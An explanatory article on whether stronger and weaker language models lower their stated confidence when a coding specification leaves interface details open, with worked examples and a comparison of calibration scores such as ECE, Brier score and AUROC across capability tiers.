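# Stated confidence and calibration in stronger and weaker language models when a specification is ambiguous

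## What stated confidence, capability tiers and open interface details are

A programmer who gives a language model a coding task can also ask how likely its code is to work. The model usually replies with a percentage. That percentage should be lower for harder tasks, and it should also be lower when the request leaves more out, because a model that has to guess what someone wants can write flawless code that does the wrong thing. Do models lower the percentage when a request has gaps? Do weaker models make this adjustment as well as stronger ones do, or are the weakest models the most overconfident?

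### A request with three gaps

An open interface detail is something that the caller of the code depends on but the specification does not fix. For the request "write a function that returns a user's recent orders", the open details include whether the newest order comes first, whether an unknown user produces an empty list or an error, and whether dates are returned as text or as date objects. A reading is one complete way of settling all the open details, so three details with two options each give eight readings.

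Now suppose that hidden tests, which the model can't see, determine whether its work counts as a success. In this example, the tests require a particular choice for each of the three details. They therefore accept only one reading, and code that follows any of the other seven fails, however carefully the model wrote it.

The request leaves some details more open than others. "Recent" suggests newest first, but nothing indicates how to handle an unknown user. People leave details out because they expect readers to fill them in. *TestJack* (2026), an audit of coding benchmarks, compares this to customers not mentioning features they take for granted. It's hard to establish which details a reader can fill in, though. *TestJack* looks at solutions that passed the official tests and counts how many models usually left out the unstated behaviour. This count is only a proxy, because several models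 can misread a request in the same way.

Some gaps are easy to miss. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) uses 26 small programming tasks, most with a plain-language ticket that seems complete but omits invalid input, empty input or boundary values. The unknown user is this kind of omission. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) uses rewritten versions of 378 short Python tasks, some ambiguously worded, some missing a requirement and some containing conflicting requirements. The orders request fits mostly in the incomplete group. The category matters little for stated confidence, since all three leave more than one possible reading.

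The orders function is invented, but published benchmarks have the same problem. SWE-bench and its successors give a model a real code repository and a description of a change, then run hidden tests on the result. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) explains that a model can implement the requested behaviour correctly and fail only because it chose a different name for a function. One task in SWE-bench Pro asks for locale detection in Ansible, an automation tool, and the hidden tests import a function called `get_best_parsable_locale` from a specific new file. In 66 of the 131 SWE-bench Pro tasks studied, the reference solution and the tests both relied on at least one newly introduced name. The sample favours tasks that add new definitions, so the share across the whole benchmark is probably lower. Such gaps are hard to remove. OpenAI introduced SWE-bench Verified to reduce underspecification,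 later recommended SWE-bench Pro after finding flawed tests and contamination in Verified, and then withdrew that recommendation because Pro also had underspecified prompts and overly strict tests.

*Relic* (2026) argues that a benchmark may hide its test cases but must state its requirements. If the specification promises support for JSON and CSV files, a hidden test may use an unseen JSON file but not a YAML file. *Zero2Repo* (2026), a benchmark of programs built from scratch, publishes an interface contract with its tasks and hides only the tests. The tests for the orders function are unfair by that standard and would be a poor measure of coding skill. They are a better measure of self-knowledge, because more careful coding can't remove the uncertainty about the unknown user, and the only useful things a model can do are report it or ask.

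### When to ask, and what the answer is for

Stated confidence is the probability of success that a model gives in words or numbers when asked. Some papers call it verbalized or self-reported confidence.

A model can be asked how confident it is before it attempts a task. *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk* (2026) uses a prompt that tells the model not to solve a mathematics problem and to give only a whole number from 0 to 100 for the chance of a correct answer in one attempt. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, call this in-advance confidence and contrast it with after-the-fact confidence. On one-step tasks, they set the reasoning budget of their reasoning models to zero, because such a model could otherwise solve the whole task in hidden reasoning before giving its estimate.

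The question can also come after the work is finished but before anyone scores it. *AgentTime* (2026) has coding agents estimate their own scores on finished programs without access to the official tests, either in the same turn as the work or in a separate one. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) ask a fresh agent built on the same model to review a finished patch and give the probability that it is correct. In one variant, the agent must look for bugs first.

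The point at which the model states its confidence could matter a good deal for the orders function. Before writing the code, the model has only the request, and the gaps are visible. Afterwards it also has a tidy function that sorts newest first and returns an empty list for unknown users, and nothing in that code shows that the request had seven other readings.

Stated confidence differs from token probabilities, which are the probabilities a model assigns to each successive piece of text it writes. Researchers such as Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision*, combine these into one score by taking, for example, the average or the minimum. Stated confidence also differs from agreement among repeated samples, which is the share of independent attempts that produce the same result. A model that sorts newest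 first in ten out of ten attempts has perfect agreement but fails every time if the tests require oldest first.

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that stated confidence is more practical than measures that need repeated runs or access to a model's internals, which commercial developers often withhold. The paper also gives the main reason for caution, which is that the number may partly reflect the prompt's framing or the model's habit of following instructions rather than any underlying uncertainty.

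People use a model's stated confidence to decide what to do with its work. A developer can use it to accept or discard a suggested change. A company can accept high-confidence patches automatically and send the rest to a human reviewer. Kaddour and colleagues have this arrangement in mind, and they warn that it becomes dangerous if the estimates are poor. When confidence is low, the task can also go to a stronger and more expensive model, or back to the requester with a question. Which is better depends on why the model is unsure. If the algorithm is hard, a stronger model may well help. If the specification doesn't say whether an unknown user should raise an error, a stronger model might guess the convention better, but it would still be guessing, and asking the requester would settle the matter.

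### Two ways for the number to be good

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it succeeds. A well-calibrated model succeeds on about 70% of the tasks where it states 70% confidence. Discrimination is how well stated confidence separates successes from failures, whatever the average confidence.

A model can have good calibration without good discrimination, or the reverse. A model that succeeds on half its tasks and answers 50% every time is perfectly calibrated, but its answers don't help anyone decide which half to review. Another model with the same success rate might answer 95% on every task it gets right and 90% on every task it gets wrong. Its discrimination is perfect, but anyone who treats those numbers as probabilities of success will accept a lot of broken code.

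Neither property by itself shows that a model detected a gap in a request. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) found that median stated confidence on multiple-choice questions was between 80% and 100% for every model and task. The larger models were better calibrated only because their higher accuracy was closer to their stated confidence, which hardly changed with size. A strong model could look well calibrated on programming tasks for the same reason and still state 90% confidence in the orders function. It is more informative to compare one model's answers to the same request with the details filled in and with the details left open.

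### Capability tiers

A capability tier is a model's place in an ordering from weaker to stronger. The clearest orderings compare models from the same developer, family and generation, such as Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. When the order isn't clear from product names, researchers can rank models by test results. Barkan and colleagues, for example, ranked the models in each family by their average score on four benchmarks of coding, science and general knowledge.

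Comparisons across developers are harder to interpret because the models differ in training as well as ability. Two models that write equally good code may have been trained differently in how to talk about it, including how readily they admit doubt. Matching models by size does not solve this problem. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), self-verification was a better signal in the Qwen model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) than in the one with 1.5 billion, but a DeepSeek model with 8 billion did not show similar reliability. The paper covers only a few sizes per family, so this result is an example and does not establish a general rule.

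Reasoning effort and release date can also be confused with capability tier. *ConfidenceBench* includes three versions of GPT-5 that share a base model and differ only in how much reasoning they do. These are settings of one model, unlike GPT-5 Mini and Nano, which are smaller models. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was among Google's most recent models in the study, yet its confidence was the worst calibrated of all fifteen models, including Google's previous generation. Comparing tiers across generations therefore risks treating a small new model as a strong one.

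Comparing models within a single family removes the largest known source of confusion, but the comparison is still imperfect. Developers rarely publish how they trained each tier, and Haiku may differ from Opus in more than ability.

### The early results

In the first large study, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic studied a series of four models ranging from 800 million to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, calibration improved with size in almost every case.

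The researchers also tested two measures of self-assessment. For P(True), the model answers a question, sees its answer again, and labels it true or false. The measure is the probability it assigns to "true". P(IK), short for "I know", is estimated before the model answers. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each question and trained the model to predict how often it would be right. Both measures generally improved with model size across tasks that included writing short Python functions. Comparing tiers on the coding results can mislead, however, because the smallest models' programs were almost always wrong, so a small model could earn a good self-assessment score just by rating nearly every program as a failure.

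One part of the study is relevant to the question about the orders function, though it tested the effect of adding information rather than leaving it out. Asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the 52-billion-parameter model had a P(IK) of 18%. When a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame was placed before the question, the figure rose to 78%. Supplying articles also raised P(IK) on average across a large set of trivia questions. On mathematics problems, showing more of a good hint raised it, while a hint from a different problem lowered it. So the model became more confident with more information, and roughly when it should have. But the orders request has no right answer until somebody decides what the function should do, whereas the rodeo question has one right answer whether or not the model is given the article.

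Kadavath and colleagues also tested whether P(IK) reflects a model's own knowledge or only a question's general difficulty. They compared two models of equal size, trained on different data, on questions that only one of them answered correctly. Each model's average P(IK) was about 6 percentage points higher on the questions only it got right than on those only the other got right, a small but real difference. If weak models mostly judge general difficulty, they will tend to be overconfident on tasks that only stronger models can do.

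P(True) is a token probability, and P(IK) comes from an extra output that the researchers trained for the purpose, so neither is strictly stated confidence. The researchers also tried having the model reply in words with 0%, 10%, 20% and so on, but they saw no major gains in early experiments and set the idea aside. They worked mainly with models before reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training on people's preferences that turns a raw language model into an assistant. When they looked briefly at models after RLHF, the token probabilities were poorly calibrated until the researchers applied a simple correction.

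*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested how well five assistants, among them ChatGPT, GPT-4 and two versions of Claude, state their confidence when asked directly. The assistants answered three sets of short factual questions. Some prompts asked for an answer and its probability together, and others asked for the probability in a second turn. The study compared these stated probabilities with the model's own answer probabilities, estimated from ten repeated samples. For GPT-4 on trivia questions, asking directly cut the average distance between confidence and accuracy from 0.078 to 0.024. On science questions it cut the distance only from 0.219 to 0.201, but asking for four guesses with a probability for each brought it down to 0.056. Having a model list the possible readings of a specification before it rates its code might help in a similar way, but the study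 didn't test this.

Asking directly didn't always help. For Claude 1 on the science questions, it worsened the same figure from 0.216 to 0.265. When confidence was measured by sampling, Claude 1 was about as well calibrated as GPT-4, but it was worse at stating its confidence as a number. Comparing the two models' stated confidence would therefore have partly measured that skill, which is the reason to compare models within one family. Tian and colleagues also left open whether their findings would hold for reasoning problems or longer answers, and their tests included no code.

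Later results are mixed. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) found that weaker models overestimated themselves on programming questions, while stronger ones judged themselves more accurately or underestimated themselves. Barkan and colleagues found that more capable Claude models were less overconfident, but they found no trend among GPT or Llama models. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) found that larger models answered questions about medical images more accurately but were no better calibrated.

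## What a calibrated model should say when a specification has several readings

For code to pass the hidden tests, a model has to choose the reading that the tests require and then implement it correctly. Its chance of success is therefore one probability multiplied by another:

chance of success = m × s

The match probability, m, is the chance that the model settles every open detail the way the tests require. Implementation skill, s, is the chance that its code is correct for the reading it chose. A complete specification has only one reading, so m is 1 and a calibrated model can state s as its confidence. When details are open, it should state m × s.

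Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, give a similar equation for chatbots. For each task the user might have in mind, they multiply the probability of that task by the probability of a given reply to it, then add up the results. The equation predicts what the model will write, but predicting success also requires comparing that prediction with what the test writer wanted.

### The orders function in numbers

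Suppose the model's choices match the author's independently, with probability 0.8 for the sort order, 0.7 for the date format and 0.6 for the unknown user. All three match with probability 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.336. We can apply this to a strong model with a skill of 0.95 and a weak one with a skill of 0.60.

| Model | Chance of success, complete specification | Chance of success, three open details | Drop |
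|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 95% | 32% | 63 points |
| Weak | 60% | 20% | 40 points |

These inputs are invented, but multiplying them shows how quickly small doubts accumulate. If a model has a 0.9 probability of guessing each of ten open details correctly, the probability that it matches on all ten is 0.35, about the same as for these three. Real specifications can have many gaps. Erata, Zhou and Huan (2026), in *Fidelity Probes for Specification-Code Alignment*, used a language model to write 911 questions about the behaviour of a credit-card application and to answer them from its written specifications alone. For 256 of them, the model judged the necessary information missing or ambiguous, though not all of those gaps would matter to a test.

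The number of readings is a poor guide to the match probability. Eight equally likely readings would give the model a 12.5% chance of a match, but some readings are much more likely than others. *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of asking whose face is on the ten-dollar bill. Canada and Australia also have ten-dollar bills, but the person asking usually means the American one.

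When a model writes code, it should normally commit to the most likely reading. If 80% of authors want orders sorted newest first, a model that always sorts that way matches 80% of them. A model that sorts newest first in 80% of its attempts and oldest first in the rest matches only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. The model should express its uncertainty through its stated confidence rather than by varying the code.

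A model that commits to one reading can also be wrong every time. *MBPP/294*, a task in a popular set of short Python problems, is to find the maximum value in a list that mixes numbers and text. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned the largest number in every trial, while the tests required the largest integer.

### Where the simple formula breaks down

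Multiplying 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 assumes that the three matches are independent, but they may not be. An author who likes strict code might want both date objects and an error for an unknown user, and a model that makes the same two choices will tend to be right about both or wrong about both. Depending on how the matches are related, the probability of getting all three right could be from 0.10 to 0.60, which would put the strong model's chance of success between about 10% and 57%.

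The formula also assumes that skill is the same for every reading. Date objects can involve time zones, which makes them harder to handle than text. If the weak model handles text well and date objects badly, its average skill of 0.60 is too low for text and too high for date objects.

Finally, a detail the specification leaves open lowers the chance of success only if the test results depend on it. In one task from DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, *TestJack* found that the request introduced a flag called `is_following_end` without defining it. The flag could mean that the user has scrolled to the end of a log, or that the user is at the end and automatic scrolling is on. All 30 solutions examined used the first meaning, while the reference solution used the second. All 30 still passed the official tests, because those tests checked the flag's starting value only with automatic scrolling on,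 where both meanings give the same result. A model that lowered its confidence because of this ambiguity would have been too cautious.

### Why the stronger model should make the larger drop

Confidence should drop by s × (1 − m). Both models in the example should lose about two-thirds of their original confidence, and the strong one should lose more percentage points because it starts higher.

If neither model adjusts its confidence for the open details, the strong model still states 95% but succeeds 32% of the time, an overconfidence gap of 63 points. The weak model still states 60% but succeeds 20% of the time, a gap of 40 points. The strong model therefore looks more overconfident in a simple comparison, even though both models ignored the open details equally.

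This matters for the claim that the weakest models are the most overconfident. Suppose the weak model states 90% confidence on complete specifications but succeeds 60% of the time, while the strong model is well calibrated. The gap between stated confidence and success rate is then 30 points larger for the weak model. If the specifications leave the three details open and neither model changes its stated confidence, the gaps become 70 points for the weak model and 63 for the strong one. The difference between the models shrinks from 30 points to 7, although neither has become better at judging itself.

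A larger drop in confidence doesn't prove better self-knowledge either. Suppose the strong model's confidence falls from 95% to 50% and the weak model's falls from 60% to 25%. The strong model's confidence has dropped by 45 points and the weak model's by 35, but the strong model is still 18 points too confident, while the weak one is only 5 points too confident.

Strong coding agents do seem to succeed much less often when tests go beyond the specification. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol read each task in SWE-bench Verified together with its tests, and flagged the 117 of 500 tasks where both models judged that the tests would reject some reasonable correct fix. The top 30 submissions solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the rest. These rates would imply a match probability of about 0.35 if the two groups were otherwise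 equally hard. Harder tasks were flagged more often, but the difference was still more than 50 percentage points at every level of difficulty.

So far both models have guessed the author's choices equally well. In practice the strong model may have learned more conventions or use more clues from the surrounding code. If it matches the three choices with probabilities 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8, its probability of matching all three rises to 0.61. Its confidence should then fall from 95% to 58%, a drop of 37 points compared with the weak model's 40. The strong model's drop is smaller whenever its probability of matching all three is above about 0.58.

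Some evidence suggests that strong agents guess well. Aggarwal and Hu's two judges flagged four tasks because the tests required things like a particular list order or an exact error message, though human annotators had considered the tasks fine. Nearly all the top submissions passed them. The agents may have guessed well, but they may also have seen the original fixes in training.

Researchers could measure m and s separately by writing a set of tests for each of the eight readings. The share of programs that pass at least one set would estimate skill, s. Of those programs, the share that pass the required set would estimate the match probability, m. Without separate estimates, it's hard to say which tier should have lowered its confidence more.

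### Missing information and missing skill

The two factors correspond roughly to the standard distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the task itself, for example when a prompt has several valid responses. *Confidence over Time* (2026) explains that it would remain even with a perfect model and unlimited training data. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model doesn't know. In the orders function, uncertainty about the author's unstated choice is aleatoric, and uncertainty about whether the code has a bug is epistemic.

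More training can make bugs rarer, but Kirchhof and colleagues argue that it can't supply information the user left out. In their example, a user asks, without naming a country, when the first Harry Potter film came out. Even a model that knew the release date in every country wouldn't know which one to give.

When a convention favors one reading, a model's risk of a mismatch can come from both missing information and not knowing the convention. Suppose 80% of the people who would write the orders request want an empty list for an unknown user. Without asking, no model can match more than 80% of them. A weaker model that knows the convention less well, and returns an empty list only two-thirds of the time, matches 60%. Half of its 40% risk of a mismatch comes from missing information and half from not knowing the convention. *TestJack* states formally that what a request implies depends on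 the reader's background knowledge, so the same request can be complete for one reader and incomplete for another.

When a specification leaves a choice open, the model's uncertainty about that choice is irreducible if it has only the request, but reducible if it can ask the user. Kirchhof and colleagues conclude that labeling uncertainty as reducible or irreducible is partly subjective in a conversation. When researchers collect stated confidence on coding tasks, the model usually can't ask, so the uncertainty can reasonably count as irreducible.

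The total risk also can't be split neatly into a share for each source. With a complete specification, the weak model has a 40% chance of failing because of its limited skill. With the three details left open, even a perfect programmer would have a 66% chance of failing. Those add up to 106%, but the weak model's actual chance of failure is 80%. Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, likewise warn against adding up their three sources of uncertainty (ambiguous input, gaps in knowledge and randomness in how the model generates text).

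Taparia and colleagues measured ambiguity by rewording trivia questions and checking whether the answers changed. In Google's Gemma models, this measure predicted errors better than randomness did at 12 and 27 billion parameters but worse at 1 billion, with no steady trend across sizes. I would not read much into this for open interface details, because every rewording of the orders request would still leave out the unknown user.

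Another approach, used in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023), is to clarify the request in several ways and measure how much the answers differ. Nahum and colleagues object that this mixes the model's own ignorance into the measure of ambiguity. A weak model might write the same code whether it is told to return an empty list or raise an error, making the request look clear. It might also write different code for two clarifications that mean the same thing, making a clear request look ambiguous. They propose counting and weighing the possible readings without generating answers. Across three sets of ambiguous and clear inputs, this raised the average AUROC, the chance of ranking a random ambiguous input above a random clear one, from 0.609 to 0.633. Guessing would score 0.5, so neither method separates ambiguous inputs from clear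 ones very well.

*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) reports that token probabilities and agreement between samples often make a model look confident on ambiguous questions, because it has settled on one reading. For some models, asking the model to state its confidence in words detected the ambiguity better.

### Three meanings of success

All these calculations define success as passing the hidden tests. Someone who asks whether code will work may instead want to know whether it correctly implements any reasonable reading, or whether it does what the author intended. The answers can be far apart. Suppose the tests for the orders function check the sort order and date format but never try an unknown user, while the author cares about all three. The strong model then has these chances of success:

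| Definition of success | Chance | Error if the model states 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct under any reasonable reading | 95% | none |
| Passes the hidden tests | 53% | 42 points too high |
| Matches everything the author intended | 32% | 63 points too high |

Tests can also check for more than the person making a request cares about. Aggarwal and Hu describe a bug report for Django, a web framework whose date selector crashed when someone entered a very large year. The tests require the repaired code to return exactly "0-0-0", which isn't in the report. Returning the user's original input would stop the crash and match how the selector already handles other invalid dates, but it fails the tests. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) discusses a case from SymPy, a mathematics library, where the report is about one missing solution to an equation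 but the tests also cover other problems fixed at the same time.

To see how often strict tests reject reasonable work, Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the tests on flagged tasks, then reran 2,186 failed patches. This time 61% passed, though some of those are probably wrong, because loosening a test also lets bad code through. When the researchers forced the model to loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29% of failed patches passed, and many of those they inspected had missed a case closely related to the reported bug.

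If every newly passing patch counted as a success, the median top-30 submission would gain 45 tasks. All of those gains are among the 117 flagged tasks, so the success rate on those tasks would rise by 38 percentage points. A model calibrated to the hidden tests on those tasks could therefore be underconfident by up to about 38 points if success meant any reasonable fix.

Weak tests cause the opposite error. *TestJack* examined 4,487 solutions that passed their official tests on five benchmarks and found that 34.4% broke a requirement of the task. In one task, a model had to make a music server store the locations of album artwork. Its code collected the image names but never created the database column to hold them, and it passed because the only graded test checked the names. Counting such failures lowered the success rate over all attempts from 50.6% to 33.2%. A model whose average confidence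 matched the official results would be about 17 points overconfident about meeting the actual requirements.

### Is it fair to count unstated choices?

One can fairly criticize the tests as a measure of coding skill because they penalize a model for choosing an empty list when nobody told it to raise an error.

When a model forecasts whether its function will pass, it has to account for the risk that the author chose a different reading, as well as the risk of a bug. A model that writes a sensible function and gives it a 32% chance of passing has made no mistake, even if the function fails.

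But the model has to know what it is predicting. If someone asks the strong model how likely its code is to be correct, 95% is a defensible answer. If they ask how likely the code is to pass hidden tests that may check choices the request leaves open, it should answer 32%. A researcher who asked the first question and scored the answer against the hidden tests would find a 63-point overconfidence gap, which could be due entirely to the wording of the question.

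Even a model that knows about the hidden tests has to guess how strict they are. It could start from how often strict tests occur. On SWE-bench Verified, a model that performs like the average top submission could state 75% on every task and be calibrated overall, but its confidence would not help identify the failures. To do better, it would have to state about 31% on the tasks with overly strict tests and 88% on the others. That is hard to do from the specification alone, whereas Aggarwal and Hu's judges could see the tests.

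People find this kind of forecast difficult too. In *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, Onagh and Nayebi (2026) asked 72 developers to write a Python program with ChatGPT-4o and predict how it would do on 33 hidden tests. Some of the tests checked plausible rules that the task description didn't state. Developers who didn't have to spell out such rules beforehand overestimated their results by about 23 percentage points. Those who first had to write down constraints, edge cases and tie-breaking rules produced programs that failed 47% fewer tests, yet they judged their programs more cautiously. Everyone received the same task description, so this caution probably came from working out what the description left open.

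## How to measure calibration fairly across stronger and weaker models

Common scores for stated confidence can rank the same two models in opposite orders. Most of these scores also change with the pass rate, so comparing stronger and weaker models may show which one codes better but little about which one judges itself better.

### Five scores on the same 100 tasks

Suppose two models attempt the same 100 programming tasks and each passes 30. Model A states 30% confidence on every task. Model B states 70% confidence on 40 tasks and passes 24 of them. It states 20% confidence on the other 60 and passes 6.

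Model A's numbers are no help in choosing which code to review. Model B's are 10 points too high in both groups, but they separate tasks with a 60% pass rate from tasks with a 10% pass rate. The scores disagree about which model is better:

| Score | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence gap | 0 points | 10 points | A |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.10 | A |
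| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.21 | 0.16 | B |
| Brier skill score | 0 | 0.24 | B |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.79 | B |

In the formulas below, c is the stated confidence on a task (from 0 to 1), x is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and p is the model's pass rate.

The overconfidence gap is the simplest:

gap = mean of c − p

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) borrows this measure from psychology. Its sign shows whether a model is overconfident or underconfident overall, but overconfidence on some tasks can cancel underconfidence on others. If model B had stated 0% confidence on the 40 tasks it handles well and 50% on the other 60, its gap would be zero, even though it would be less confident on the tasks it handles better.

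For the expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort the tasks into groups of similar stated confidence and average the errors by group size:

ECE = sum over groups of (share of tasks in the group) × |mean confidence − pass rate|

Model B's ECE is 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.10, or 0.10. The result depends on where the researchers draw the group boundaries. With a single group, even the backwards model would have an ECE of zero. Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) warn in *Beyond Confidence* that ECE can hide severe errors in one part of the range. Spiess, Gros and colleagues (2024) point out in *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* that a model can also get an ECE near zero by stating its overall pass rate every time, as Model A does.

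The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

Brier = mean of (c − x)²

Model B's 24 passes at 70% add 0.09 each, its 16 failures at 70% add 0.49 each, its 6 passes at 20% add 0.64 each, and its 54 failures at 20% add 0.04 each. The total is 16, and dividing by 100 tasks gives 0.16.

If all tasks in a group have the same stated confidence, the Brier score splits exactly into three parts:

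Brier = reliability − resolution + outcome variance

Reliability is the average squared distance between each group's confidence and its pass rate, so a lower value is better despite the name. Resolution is the average squared distance between each group's pass rate and the overall pass rate, so a higher value is better. Outcome variance, p(1 − p), depends only on how often the model passes. Model A's score is 0 − 0 + 0.21, and model B's is 0.01 − 0.06 + 0.21. Miscalibration worsens model B's score by 0.01, and separating tasks it is more likely to pass from tasks it is less likely to pass improves the score by 0.06.

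The total doesn't show which part is responsible, and the outcome variance makes totals hard to compare between models with different pass rates. The Brier skill score deals with part of this problem by using a constant forecast of p as the reference:

skill = 1 − Brier / (p(1 − p))

A skill of 0 means the model did no better than the constant forecast, and a skill of 1 is perfect. For comparison, Spiess and colleagues mention that the German weather service treats 0.05 as the minimum for a good forecast and that the news site FiveThirtyEight reported about 0.13 for its World Cup predictions. Skill becomes unstable when a model passes almost all or almost none of its tasks. If a model passes 2 tasks out of 100, stating 100% confidence on just one task it fails lowers its skill by about 0.5.

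To compute AUROC, researchers pair every success with every failure and calculate the share of pairs in which the success had the higher confidence, counting each tie as half. Model B has 30 × 70 = 2,100 pairs. The success has higher confidence in 1,296 of them and ties in 708, so the AUROC is (1,296 + 354) / 2,100, or 0.79. AUROC does not depend on the level of confidence.

Model B is also easier to correct. Someone with past results could replace its 70% with 60% and its 20% with 10%, which would bring the ECE to zero and the Brier score to 0.15. No such adjustment would make model A informative, because all its answers are the same.

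### Good calibration scores with little information behind them

Real confidence signals can behave like model A. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) registered their hypotheses, then compared three signals in small Qwen2.5 models on factual and mathematical questions. The first was stated confidence, which the model chose from five labels between "certain" and "no idea" and which was then converted to a probability. The second was a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity, and the third was agreement among ten sampled answers.

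ECE could not separate the three. It was 0.036 for stated confidence, 0.037 for the probe and 0.043 for agreement, and the difference between best and worst was small enough to be chance. The researchers then looked at the 842 questions for which they had all three signals:

| Signal | ECE, 15 groups | ECE, 10 groups | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.037 | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
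| Probe | 0.050 | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement | 0.070 | 0.068 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence had the lowest ECE but only half as much resolution as agreement did. The models were right on 28% of these questions, so skill was about 0.15 for stated confidence and 0.28 for agreement. The choice of groups also mattered, since the probe looked clearly worse than stated confidence with 15 groups and about equal with 10.

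After the researchers calibrated it, stated confidence scored well on ECE because it stayed near the overall success rate. Its resolution was modest, and even that may overstate how well the models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, because the researchers calibrated each combination of model and question set separately. The adjusted numbers therefore partly reflect which question sets were hard.

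Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, found the same problem in code. They used token probabilities instead of stated confidence, but both can be scored the same way. CodeLlama, a 7-billion-parameter model, passed 6.5% of the tasks in BigCodeBench, a set of Python tasks that rely on many software libraries. Its average token confidence had a Brier score of 0.856, which fell to 0.061 after the researchers recalibrated it by fitting a curve from confidence to past results. A constant forecast of 6.5% also scores 0.061, so the skill was only about 0.001 despite the 93% drop in the score. On MBPP+, an easier set of short problems, recalibration cut the same model's score from 0.459 to 0.248, again with a skill of about 0.001.

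A signal with near-zero skill can still be useful. When Rathnasuriya and Yang kept only the 10% of CodeLlama's MBPP+ programs with the highest confidence, 66% of them passed, compared with 46% overall. That gain is sizeable, but it rests on about 38 programs. On BigCodeBench, the same rule selected no passing programs. In their study of models that classify code as defective or vulnerable, they reported that recalibration often improved calibration scores without consistently improving decisions about which predictions to accept.

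### How the pass rate distorts comparisons between tiers

A model's pass rate limits how overconfident or underconfident it can be on average. A model that passes 5% of its tasks can be underconfident by at most 5 points, because its mean confidence can't fall below zero, but it can be overconfident by up to 95 points. For a model that passes 95%, the limits are reversed. If both models gave random confidence scores averaging 50%, the weak one would look 45 points overconfident and the strong one 45 points underconfident, even though neither model's scores would be related to which tasks it passed.

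The same thing happens when both tiers state the same confidence on every task. Yang, Zhang and colleagues work out the scores for a constant confidence q in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026). The ECE is the distance between q and the pass rate p, and the Brier score is q² + p(1 − 2q). If two models state 90% on everything, the one that passes 60% of tasks has an ECE of 0.30 and a Brier score of 0.33, while the one that passes 90% has an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.09. In their experiments, a larger advantage in accuracy tended to come with a larger advantage in ECE (a correlation of −0.67 over 40 comparisons).

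The Brier score can also make a very weak model look good. A model that passes 5% of its tasks and always states 5% confidence scores 0.048. A calibrated model that passes half its tasks would need a resolution of about 0.20, out of a possible 0.25, to match that score.

*Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) gives an example with two older models from the same family. On questions about the contents of tables, GPT-4o had a better ECE than the smaller GPT-4o-mini, 0.234 against 0.300. But its AUROC was 0.522, barely better than guessing, while the smaller model's was 0.664. GPT-4o's Brier score was also 0.234. A model that stated 100% confidence in every answer and was wrong 23.4% of the time would get the same ECE and Brier score. GPT-4o's advantage in ECE therefore probably came from answering more questions correctly.

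Confidence also tends to change less than difficulty does. As a result, people are overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. Michael and colleagues found the same pattern in language models, including on LifeEval, a test they built from life-expectancy tables. They think the simplest explanation is regression to the mean. Difficulty affects accuracy directly, but it affects confidence only through a noisy judgment, so confidence changes less.

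Two models can follow the same rule for stated confidence and still look differently calibrated because their pass rates differ. If the rule is 35 points plus half the pass rate, a strong model that passes 90% of its tasks states 80% and looks 10 points underconfident. A weak model that passes 30% states 50% and looks 20 points overconfident. A researcher would conclude that the weak model was the overconfident one, even though the rule is the same.

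*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) reports that when agents moved to a harder set of command-line tasks, their predicted success fell less than their actual success, and the overconfidence gaps grew by 2 to 3 points. Leaving interface details out of a specification also lowers the pass rate, so it can widen the gap in the same way. A similar rise on such specifications would not by itself show that a model had trouble noticing ambiguity.

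### Ways to put tiers on an equal footing

One remedy is to equalize the models' pass rates. Researchers can discard some of the stronger model's results until its pass rate matches the weaker one's, but this wastes data and adds noise. Yang and colleagues prefer to keep all the results and reweight them. To lower a model's pass rate from 90% to 60%, they would count each pass as two-thirds of a task and each failure as four tasks. In another version, they keep only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong.

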